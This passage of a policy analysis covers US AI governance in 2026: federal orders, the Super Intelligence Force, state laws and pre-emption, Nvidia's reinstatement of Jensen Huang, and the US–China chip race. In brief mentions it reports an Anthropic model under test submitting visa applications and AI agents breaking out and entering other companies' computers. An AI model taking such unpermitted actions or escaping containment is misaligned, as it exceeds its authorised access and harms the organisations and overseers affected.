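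The order was part of a longer reversal. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, approved of parts of the new order, including classified testing by the National Security Agency. He told CyberScoop that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

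### Licensing by another route

The clause against licensing protected companies less than its supporters may have expected. Within two weeks of the order's signing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls, and the company took down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios described this as, in effect, a licensing regime that could spread to other developers. Lutnick used powers that the Commerce Department already had. This did not breach the order, which said only that one of its sections created no power to license models.

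The episode also raised Lutnick's standing. People familiar with the administration had described him as out of favour, but afterwards he stood beside Trump at the G7 summit and led talks on access to advanced models. He had the authority to sign a binding letter, which Sacks lacked despite his ability to persuade the president.

By September the same difference in legal power was causing friction between Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Michael Kratsios runs. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) quotes a source who dismissed the science office as "thinkers" without regulatory authority. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina, the two offices each ran a day of the programme. Kratsios interviewed Elon Musk by video, and Lutnick stressed that his guests had come in person.

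The rivalry over guests was trivial, but the administration still had several important decisions to make. It had finished a framework for reviewing frontier models before release but had not published it. It also had not decided whether to create an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, as Demis Hassabis had proposed, or what should replace Biden's rule on exports of AI chips and models. American officials nevertheless spent the summit urging other countries not to set up new AI regulators.

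The reviews went ahead, and by early October Commerce had used the voluntary process on top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Curi reports. Some press accounts in May used the word "paralysis", which fits the spring better than the autumn. But the process had a large gap. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that the process exempted open models, which users can customise and which Chinese companies often produce. An executive whose company had been briefed on the policy said the exemption made no sense, because open models could be just as dangerous.

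### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to bring the factions together. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs: Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent are members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, are outside advisers. The group reports to Trump and Wiles.

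Every camp is therefore represented in the group, which should make a last-minute veto less likely, since members can object in the meetings. It also makes a strong recommendation less likely. The charter asks for plans against AI-enabled threats and, in the same sentence, for "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture", so both Wiles and Sacks can cite it in support of their positions. Clayton, who is supposed to bring the group together, has taken a position on one of the main questions, telling CNBC that no American should think a coordinated slowdown was a good strategy.

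*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) points out that the force has no statutory authority. It can recommend how agencies should use their existing powers, but it cannot make rules or fine companies. Its main tasks are to review the risks of AI and how the government learns about breaches, hacks and similar incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days to report. That period began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter at its first official meeting, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. Counting from the announcement instead would put the deadline at the start of that month.

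The force took its first action before that meeting. An Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that slow notification and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The force has no power to punish anyone, but companies could still take such a warning seriously if they believe that Commerce or the Pentagon supports it, and after Anthropic's experience they might.

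The leaders divided the work at their first meeting and did not discuss new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government of incidents, while Clayton and Cairncross handle the White House accord. The group also commissioned the president's science council, which Sacks was co-chairing in May, to write a report on the risks of AI, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Whoever assesses the risks has a good deal of influence over the remedies, so choosing the council probably helps the opponents of regulation more than a seat on the force would.

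In an interview with Curi, Kupor defended the lack of rules, arguing that legislation based on today's knowledge could become obsolete almost immediately and have unwanted effects. This argument is stronger against detailed technical limits than against a duty to report incidents, which does not depend on how a model works.

Progress on reporting has been slow. On 12 November the task force discussed national reporting standards and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to disclose AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A 2015 law already gave companies some legal protection for sharing such information, but it was due to expire in December, and only Congress can renew it. On 3 December members of the task force met the companies that had signed the accord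 and set its first deadlines.

### What the midterm elections changed

The elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majority at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

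These majorities are large, but the Democrats cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so the Democrats must find at least four Republicans. Overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of each house, so even if every Democrat votes in favour, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this because he thinks the threat of a veto will push Congress towards light regulation, but it could just as easily result in no law at all.

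The Democrats can investigate without anyone's consent, and they have promised to examine chip exports, AI companies' disclosure of incidents, and Trump's part in returning Nvidia's chief executive to his job. Officials who could settle an argument in private may now have to explain it under oath. That might discourage last-minute phone calls, but it might also lead officials to keep fewer written records.

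The new majority is also divided. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a party split in January over whether to attack technology billionaires or court innovators. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees, much the same complaint Cairncross had about the Treasury.

The elections may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. Attorneys general enforce state AI laws and defend them in court. Two of them also obtained terms in OpenAI's restructuring that no federal agency had asked for.

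### Attempts to displace state law

Under the Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can pre-empt state laws expressly, and courts can also find that a state law is pre-empted because it conflicts with a federal scheme. An agency can sometimes pre-empt state law by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. These limits on executive power matter because three of the five attempts at pre-emption listed below came from the executive branch.

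| Date | Attempt | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill | None: the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order telling the Justice Department to sue states, and denying some broadband grants to states with "onerous" AI laws | Binds federal agencies; leaves state laws in force unless a court strikes them down |
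| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | None: a request to Congress |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposal declaring some state rules impliedly pre-empted | A draft statement of the agency's view, open to challenge |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill | None unless Congress passes it |

The dates come mostly from two Broadband Breakfast articles published on 29 November, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, has argued at each stage that the administration lacks the power it claims. He is right that Trump cannot abolish state laws by executive order, but the order stops short of attempting that and instead tries to make those laws expensive to keep.

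A state that expects years of litigation over an AI law has a reason to settle even if it would win. In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI, and xAI and the Justice Department later sued to stop it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relied on giving people notice and, according to EPIC, removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were probably not the only cause, since the legislature had already postponed the original law in 2025 under pressure from business.

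The Justice Department has kept this option open. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that on 13 October the department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over the open cases and staff of the AI task force it had announced in January. The new body will coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI and its prosecutions of people who misuse it, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

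### What the states require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who disclose serious risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish and follow safety protocols, but gives them 72 hours to report an incident. OpenAI treats these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as models for federal legislation.

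Neither California's law nor New York's, as first enacted, required developers to hire an independent auditor. Two other California bills addressed auditing in their original 2025 versions. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify AI models, with some protection in court for developers that obtained a certificate, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state. Registration would help with the problem of companies choosing and paying the people who check them, which also affects the White House accord.

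Connecticut enacted a broad AI law in 2026 over the technology industry's objections. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a bill that would have required safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblower protections. He plans to reintroduce it.

The industry objects to the number of rules as much as to their content. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. Its president, Matt Schruers, made a better argument at a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that some states require companies to verify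 users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it, and that small companies can least afford to sort out such conflicts. His argument applies less to frontier safety laws, which cover a handful of very large developers.

### A ceiling or a floor

The FRONTIER Act began as a compromise between Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their draft in June. The bill they introduced in July covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules for businesses that merely use AI. Fiefia objected to the three-year preemption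 because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

On 19 November, after the elections, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal law a minimum standard instead of a ceiling. It would override state laws that protect people less than the federal law does and leave stronger ones in force. If the federal law required companies to report incidents within seven days, for example, New York's 72-hour rule would survive but California's 15-day rule would not. If a state set a shorter deadline but defined an incident more narrowly, someone would have to decide which law was more protective.

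Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may now go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The bill has changed as the balance of power in Congress has shifted, which is a form of reversal even though the bill had not yet become law. A company that supported the bill in July to get one national rule would get much less of what it wanted from the November version.

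The change also makes a deal with Trump harder. In Putnam's terms, the White House's win-set contains laws that replace state rules with light federal ones, but a federal floor would replace only the state rules weaker than it. Butler suggested that the two sides could meet if Congress matched the strongest state protections. States would then have less reason to go further, and companies would in practice face something close to a single rule. But Sacks and his allies would resist a rule that strict. Neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

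### Whether the divisions protect anyone

Madison would have distinguished between quarrels inside the executive branch and conflict between the federal government and the states. In *The Federalist 51* he described dividing power between two levels of government, and again within each level, as a "double security" for the people's rights. State officials fit his conditions well because they answer to their own voters, the federal government cannot dismiss them, and they can resist in court.

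Bessent, Lutnick and Hegseth owe their jobs to the president, so none of them can resist him for long, and they compete for his approval. Their rivalry still has some value. When Hegseth's department was punishing Anthropic, the company could talk to Bessent, and Amazon could take its worries about Anthropic's safety to the Treasury without going through the Pentagon. A single AI ministry under Hegseth or Bessent might have made fewer coordination mistakes but corrected its larger mistakes more slowly. But the rivalry stops acting as a check as soon as one faction wins the president over.

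States have kept AI rules in place while federal officials argued. SB 53 stayed in force through the scrapped order, the export controls and the launch of the task force, and no federal official could suspend it with a phone call. The 99–1 vote shows that senators of both parties were unwilling to remove state power without replacing it. Governors of both parties took a similar position on 22 November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that they want the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to keep control over how people use AI in areas the states already regulate.

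Yet a law can stay in force and accomplish little. SB 53 was in force during the summer of 2026, when AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after outside researchers had found them, as CNA notes. The law mainly counts cases where someone is hurt as critical incidents, and the reports are confidential, so it did little to inform the public about agents that broke into other companies' computers. States also have no access to the classified tests that the June order set up, and no authority over exports.

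Under the governors' division of labour, the federal government would handle catastrophic risks. The laws in California and New York address these risks because Congress has passed no statute. If the states limited themselves to consumer protection and child safety before Congress acted, frontier developers would be left with a voluntary accord, a voluntary review and whatever the commerce secretary set out in further letters.

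## Nvidia's board and the White House, November 2026

The commerce secretary also controls exports of the chips that frontier developers use to train their models, and Nvidia supplies most of those chips. In November 2026 Nvidia's board accepted the resignation of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said it did not intend to bring him back. Five days after that statement, the board voted to reinstate him, as President Trump wanted.

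### Why it matters who runs Nvidia

Nvidia held more than 90% of the market for AI chips in mid-2025, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). Google designs its own chips and rents them to others, so Nvidia is not the only company that decides who can train a frontier model. But a developer that Nvidia supplies last may have to wait or train a smaller model.

The US government also depends on Nvidia to make its export controls work. Nvidia needs a licence to sell its most powerful chips to China, but smugglers can move a chip there after Nvidia has lawfully sold it to a data centre in Singapore. Officials cannot inspect every server. Nvidia knows what each customer has ordered and can ask where the chips are, so it is more likely than they are to notice if any are missing. But it has little financial reason to look hard, because it earns the same from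 a chip wherever the chip ends up.

Huang has also influenced the export controls. In July 2025 the administration lifted a ban on selling one Nvidia chip to China shortly after he met Trump. Mint's *With billions at risk, Nvidia CEO buys his way out* reports that Trump then demanded 20% of the revenue and Huang bargained him down to 15%. A chief executive without Huang's relationship with Trump might have won less.

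### Resignation and return

On 8 November the board announced an independent investigation after press reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted Huang. The reports concerned an undisclosed relationship between Huang and a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and major Nvidia customer. US officials reportedly suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Nobody has proved this, and Beijing denies it. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*.

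The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day without giving a reason. It made the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, its first chair. On 17 November Huang offered to come back. Hours later Jones told investors that Huang had resigned voluntarily after disclosing behaviour that broke the company's code of conduct, and that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO". Mint's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* reports that the board had already hired a search firm.

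By the next morning about 198,000 people had signed a petition for Huang's return, including some 10,000 who said they worked at Nvidia. The signatories asked the board to reinstate him while the investigation continued, or until there was "compelling evidence" that his departure was in the company's interest, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*.

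Trump had said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" Huang's return. At the end of that week he asked Vice President JD Vance to speak to Huang and work with the board. Haberman, Swan and Barnes report in *Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia* that Vance set about getting the directors two things they would need: an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. On Sunday 22 November Trump publicly urged the company to take Huang back. The board voted unanimously to do so that day and announced the decision on the 23rd.

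### Pressure from the market and from the president

The decision belonged to the board. It appoints the chief executive, and under Nvidia's bylaws a majority of directors can remove any officer with or without cause, as Outlook India's *After Jensen Huang's Exit, Who Holds The Reins At Nvidia?* (2026) explains. All ten directors who remained after Huang left counted as independent. President Trump had no formal say, and he did not legally override the board, since the directors met and voted. But if the directors would have kept Huang out had Trump not intervened, then Trump in effect made the decision.

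Trump claims much of the credit for Huang's reinstatement. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," he said, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Semafor and CNN both reported that he dialled into a board meeting, but he declined to confirm this. He had reason to exaggerate his role after the share price jumped. Haberman and colleagues say it is unclear how much pressure he needed to exert, and the directors have not explained why they changed their minds.

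No public account describes a government threat to Nvidia like the one Defense Secretary Hegseth made to Anthropic in February. But the government still had several ways to hurt Nvidia, and the directors would have known this without being told. The Commerce Department licenses the company's exports, and the Securities and Exchange Commission had reportedly just begun investigating it (Engadget, *NVIDIA's board chair says the company is not considering reinstating Jensen Huang*).

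The assurances gave the White House a less obvious kind of influence. Directors cannot find out for themselves whether intelligence agencies regard someone as a threat, so only the government could remove that obstacle to Huang's return. The assurances could have helped a board that already wanted him back, or deprived a reluctant board of its best excuse for refusing. The board's refusal on 17 November is more consistent with reluctance, though directors who refuse in public may have doubts in private.

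The directors also had a falling share price to worry about.

| Date | Nvidia share price |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | $239.24, a record |
| 11 November, before the resignation became public | about $174 |
| 20 November, the last trading day before the vote | about $126 |
| 23 November | $165.05 |

The two approximate prices are calculated from percentage changes reported by dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Resigns; Stock Down 10%* (2026) and WFTV. They imply that the stock fell nearly 28% while Huang was away. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO following unanimous vote by company board* gives 24%, apparently measured from a later price. The stock had fallen only about 11% by 17 November, so on either figure more than half of the fall came after Jones had ruled out Huang's return.

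Huang's resignation doesn't explain all of the fall in Nvidia's shares. They had been falling before he resigned, when investors were worried about an AI bubble, and they kept falling even after Nvidia reported on 17 November that quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion. Their rise of more than 31% on the day he was reinstated is better evidence than the fall that investors wanted him back, because the S&P 500 rose by only 4.7%. But Trump also said that day that the government had no evidence of a crime by Huang, which may explain part of the rise.

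Trump told CNBC that the market's decline had "probably" affected his thinking about Huang, so the fall in the shares put pressure on the directors directly and also gave Trump a reason to press them. He had earlier suggested Tim Cook, the former head of Apple, for the job, and was reportedly unimpressed by a television interview Kress gave that week, according to ABP Live's *Trump Led White House Push To Bring Jensen Huang Back To Nvidia*.

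Trump and Vance also saw Huang, who favours open models, as a counterweight to companies that keep their models closed, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Greek by Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ έβαλε τον Βανς να πείσει τη Nvidia για την επιστροφή*. On this account, the White House was taking a side in a dispute within the AI industry as well as rescuing a share price. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said that Trump apparently still owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. Huang testified that he had not known of any such stake and did not believe that Trump expected anything in return, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s grilling by US senators*.

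The public evidence cannot show whether the market or the president mattered more, because both pressures grew in the same few days. Perhaps the fall in the shares made the directors want to reconsider, and the assurances let them do it within a weekend. Records from 17 to 20 November would be the best test. The market mattered more if directors were discussing Huang's return before Vance contacted them, and the president mattered more if they were still interviewing other candidates on the Saturday. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, has called for subpoenas of board members.

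### Good for shareholders, and for whom else

Nvidia's directors owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, whereas OpenAI's in 2023 owed theirs to a mission, so Nvidia's board has a good defence. Its decision raised the share price by about $39 in a day, and no investigation had found that Huang broke the law. NPR's *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter invests in Nvidia, had complained of a rush to judgement before anyone had learned what Huang had done. The board also kept its investigation open and kept Jones as a separate chair, a role that had never existed at Nvidia under Huang.

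The weak point in this defence is that Jones gave the code of conduct as his reason on the 17th, and nothing the government said about spying or criminal charges could alter a breach of it. Nvidia said the board had satisfied itself of Huang's "candor" in a series of discussions. Huang later testified that he had not volunteered information about the relationships to the board while they were going on. Kathleen Day, who lectures on corporate governance at Johns Hopkins University, called the reinstatement "wallpapering over mold" and said it was done for a short-term boost to the share price. A columnist in Mint thought Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's did.

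Critics in Congress came from both parties and cared more about chips than corporate governance. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, said the rush to reinstate Huang showed that Congress needed to act. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang that he didn't care how indispensable people thought he was (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

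These critics and the board can both be right, because shareholders' interests differ from the public's. Shareholders gain when Nvidia sells more chips, even if those chips help a Chinese developer catch up. Some investors may have wanted Huang back because he argues for looser controls. The share price is therefore good evidence of expected profits, but almost no evidence of whether Nvidia will track its chips more carefully.

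The government's assurance was also limited. Trump attributed it to the attorney general, who had reportedly confirmed that the government had no evidence of lawbreaking by Huang. The assurance reflected only the evidence the government held at the time, while inquiries were still under way, and it did not cover Nvidia or the former Megaspeed executive. Trump had also said that nobody in his government had briefed him about the matter, but Haberman and colleagues report that advisers, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio, had done so at least twice.

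Trump told them he had checked with Blanche and with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, because he did not want to recommend Huang and then see him indicted. That was prudent, but it leaves the prosecutors in a difficult position because they work for a president who has publicly said that Huang did nothing wrong. Sceptics will doubt that they looked if they find nothing, and they will have to contradict the president to report any wrongdoing.

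### The inquiries into diverted chips

The administration took a much harder line on Megaspeed. On 16 November it announced a criminal investigation of the company and new rules to stop Chinese firms from remotely using advanced chips in data centres abroad. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its "entity list", so American companies will probably not get licences to supply it. Megaspeed says that its business is lawful.

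Before that, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce's oversight of Megaspeed's purchases, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick faced criticism for being too close to Huang. Trump's intervention appeared to undercut Bessent and left Lutnick aligned with the president. Lutnick still faced pressure from the Senate Banking Committee, which authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

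Huang answered questions from House members in private for nearly 12 hours on 1 December. According to the committee summary cited in *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026), he could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, how much it had earned from them or why it had stopped. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of "willful blindness". The phrase matters legally because US export rules can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as knowing it. But this was Mast's opinion of the testimony, and no court or agency has made such a finding about Huang.

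The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave the committees much fuller answers. In June 2025 he had put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies to which Nvidia would not sell. Five months later Huang said in an interview that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Huang now says that he learned of the listing "sometime later" and cannot remember when, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. CBS News' *Nvidia lawyer contradicted Jensen Huang in interview, GOP chairman says* reports that the Republican chairs thought Teter's account conflicted with Huang's.

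The listing can count for or against Nvidia. Its lawyers did their job by cutting off a suspect customer 17 months before the government blacklisted it. But if the chief executive did not know they had done so, he was assuring the public without asking the people who had the facts. Lawmakers still need to establish what made Teter suspicious and how much of that Nvidia told the Commerce Department at the time.

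In public testimony on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it believed was passing them on to China or would do so. Both statements can be true, because the second is about what Nvidia believed. By early December, none of the inquiries had published a conclusion about how many chips had reached China or who was responsible.

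### What the new committee can do

On 17 November, while Huang was still out, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. It consists of independent directors, who are hiring lawyers and advisers with experience in national security. Nvidia later created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. It has also developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. Huang conceded in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

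A committee of this kind can demand sales records, question managers without the chief executive in the room and recommend that the board end a contract. If it had existed in June 2025, Teter could have taken his suspicions about Megaspeed straight to directors, who could have asked Huang about them. But Nvidia has described the committee's role only as oversight and has not said that it can block a sale. The chief compliance officer will report to the separate nominations and corporate governance committee. A warning about a customer could therefore reach one committee but not the other, unless they arrange to share it.

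The committee's members also come from the board that changed its mind about Huang within five days. Their independence would be tested most by a large sale that Huang and the president wanted but the compliance staff distrusted. The committee may find it easier to insist on routine checks, which few people would openly oppose. Trump himself called on Nvidia to continue a "thorough internal investigation" of its compliance with export controls, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Directors who wanted to press Huang for answers could cite this request from the president, who had helped him return.

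## Rivalry between the United States, China and allied governments

Many American officials describe the United States and China as racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and believe that the first country to build it will dominate the rest. This belief makes Nvidia's chips politically sensitive and shapes most arguments about slowing AI development, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's case against a pause.

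### How far there is a race

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites two signs that Americans increasingly believe an AI race is under way. President Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most mental work. Companies, too, describe a race. In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" (quoted in Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

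*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the reasoning behind such statements the dominance doctrine. The doctrine holds that once AI can do most AI research by itself, even a small lead will keep growing. The leader can then invent weapons and defences that nobody else can match, and use them to disarm its rivals, perhaps even nuclear-armed ones, with little harm to itself. The doctrine also assumes that the leader will be able to control what it has built.

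Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, as concluding that the narrative of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these actors probably believe it, while others may exaggerate the Chinese threat because they benefit from policies that assume one. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that AI might reach a point where the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. He doubts, however, that China is trying to get there first.

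The public record mostly suggests that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence, since Chinese leaders do not talk about getting there first. But a secret programme would leave little public evidence, and the chief executive of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, has called human-level AI the company's primary objective. Public spending doesn't show whether the two governments are racing, because both had ordinary economic reasons to support chipmaking. Congress approved $39 billion in 2022 to subsidise American chip factories, and China set up a chip fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024.

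Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the United States has consistently acted as if it were in a race, because it lets China buy some powerful chips and has not imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The point about secrecy is now weaker, because Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

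Overall, the evidence of racing is stronger for Washington than for Beijing, but that may change. Rendall and colleagues warn that China could feel compelled to race if Americans keep saying it already is.

### Controls on chips

Each government's restrictions are easier to establish than its intentions. The United States has limited China's access to advanced chips since 2022, though its policy has changed direction several times.

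| Date | Change in US policy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | President Biden restricts sales to China of advanced chips and the tools to make them | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden issues a rule controlling where advanced chips may go worldwide | Tighter, until Trump's administration withdraws it in May |
| April 2025 | Trump's administration bans sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy the earlier limits | Tighter |
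| July 2025 | It lifts the H20 ban | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump agrees to let China buy the more powerful H200 under certain conditions | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | The Commerce Department acts against Chinese use of chips in foreign data centres | Tighter |

The November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Trump had suggested that week that China might be able to buy Blackwell chips, which are better than the H200, in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China has some leverage because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November.

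Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that US export controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting minerals and made a joint safety regime impossible. He also says they have not stopped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek from producing advanced models. But Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power. DeepSeek's success shows that Chinese developers could build good models despite the controls, but not how good those models would have been with more chips.

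According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said on 20 November that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thought was many years behind. Chinese companies that could rent faster Blackwell chips in Malaysia may simply have had little need to buy H200s. If so, H200 orders should rise once the November rule takes hold.

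### Differences inside China

Chinese organisations also have different interests in this dispute, though outsiders can see little of how they resolve their differences. Huawei, which is trying to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China, gains customers when American chips are hard to get. DeepSeek and other developers would do better with the best chips available, whoever makes them. The commerce ministry threatens retaliation while the foreign ministry promotes dialogue on AI. The two ministries could disagree, or they could be carrying out different parts of the same policy.

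Triolo says that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection to its military. Even if he is right, the military could use their work, since anyone can download many Chinese models. China also has a group of AI safety researchers. Triolo attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 at which China introduced a network of organisations that test models and study their risks. It is unknown whether these researchers can block a decision, as a faction in the strict sense could.

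### Less safety and weaker rules

The most direct danger of a race is that developers take fewer precautions, as they do in the race models. Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the United States and China to share what they learn about safety.

Even developers who mean well may disagree about whether a model is safe, and the least cautious of them can decide the outcome for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 41%.

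Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer, because a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to work on safety and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if China accepted American dominance without going to war and the American government used its lead to work on safety. They see little sign that Trump's administration would do so. A monopoly on superintelligence might also help someone become a dictator inside the United States.

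Fear of China can weaken laws as well as companies' precautions. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "regulation sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. Supporters of the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, for instance, warned in 2025 that America would lose to China without it. Abiri disputes the three assumptions this argument depends on: that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that rules slow developers down a great deal, and that the extra speed makes the country safer overall.

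He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained through deregulation would soon disappear. Test scores are a rough guide, because a small difference in scores can represent many months of work. But Dario Amodei's more recent estimate of the lead, 6 to 12 months, is also short. A 30-day government review of each new model would use up between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead.

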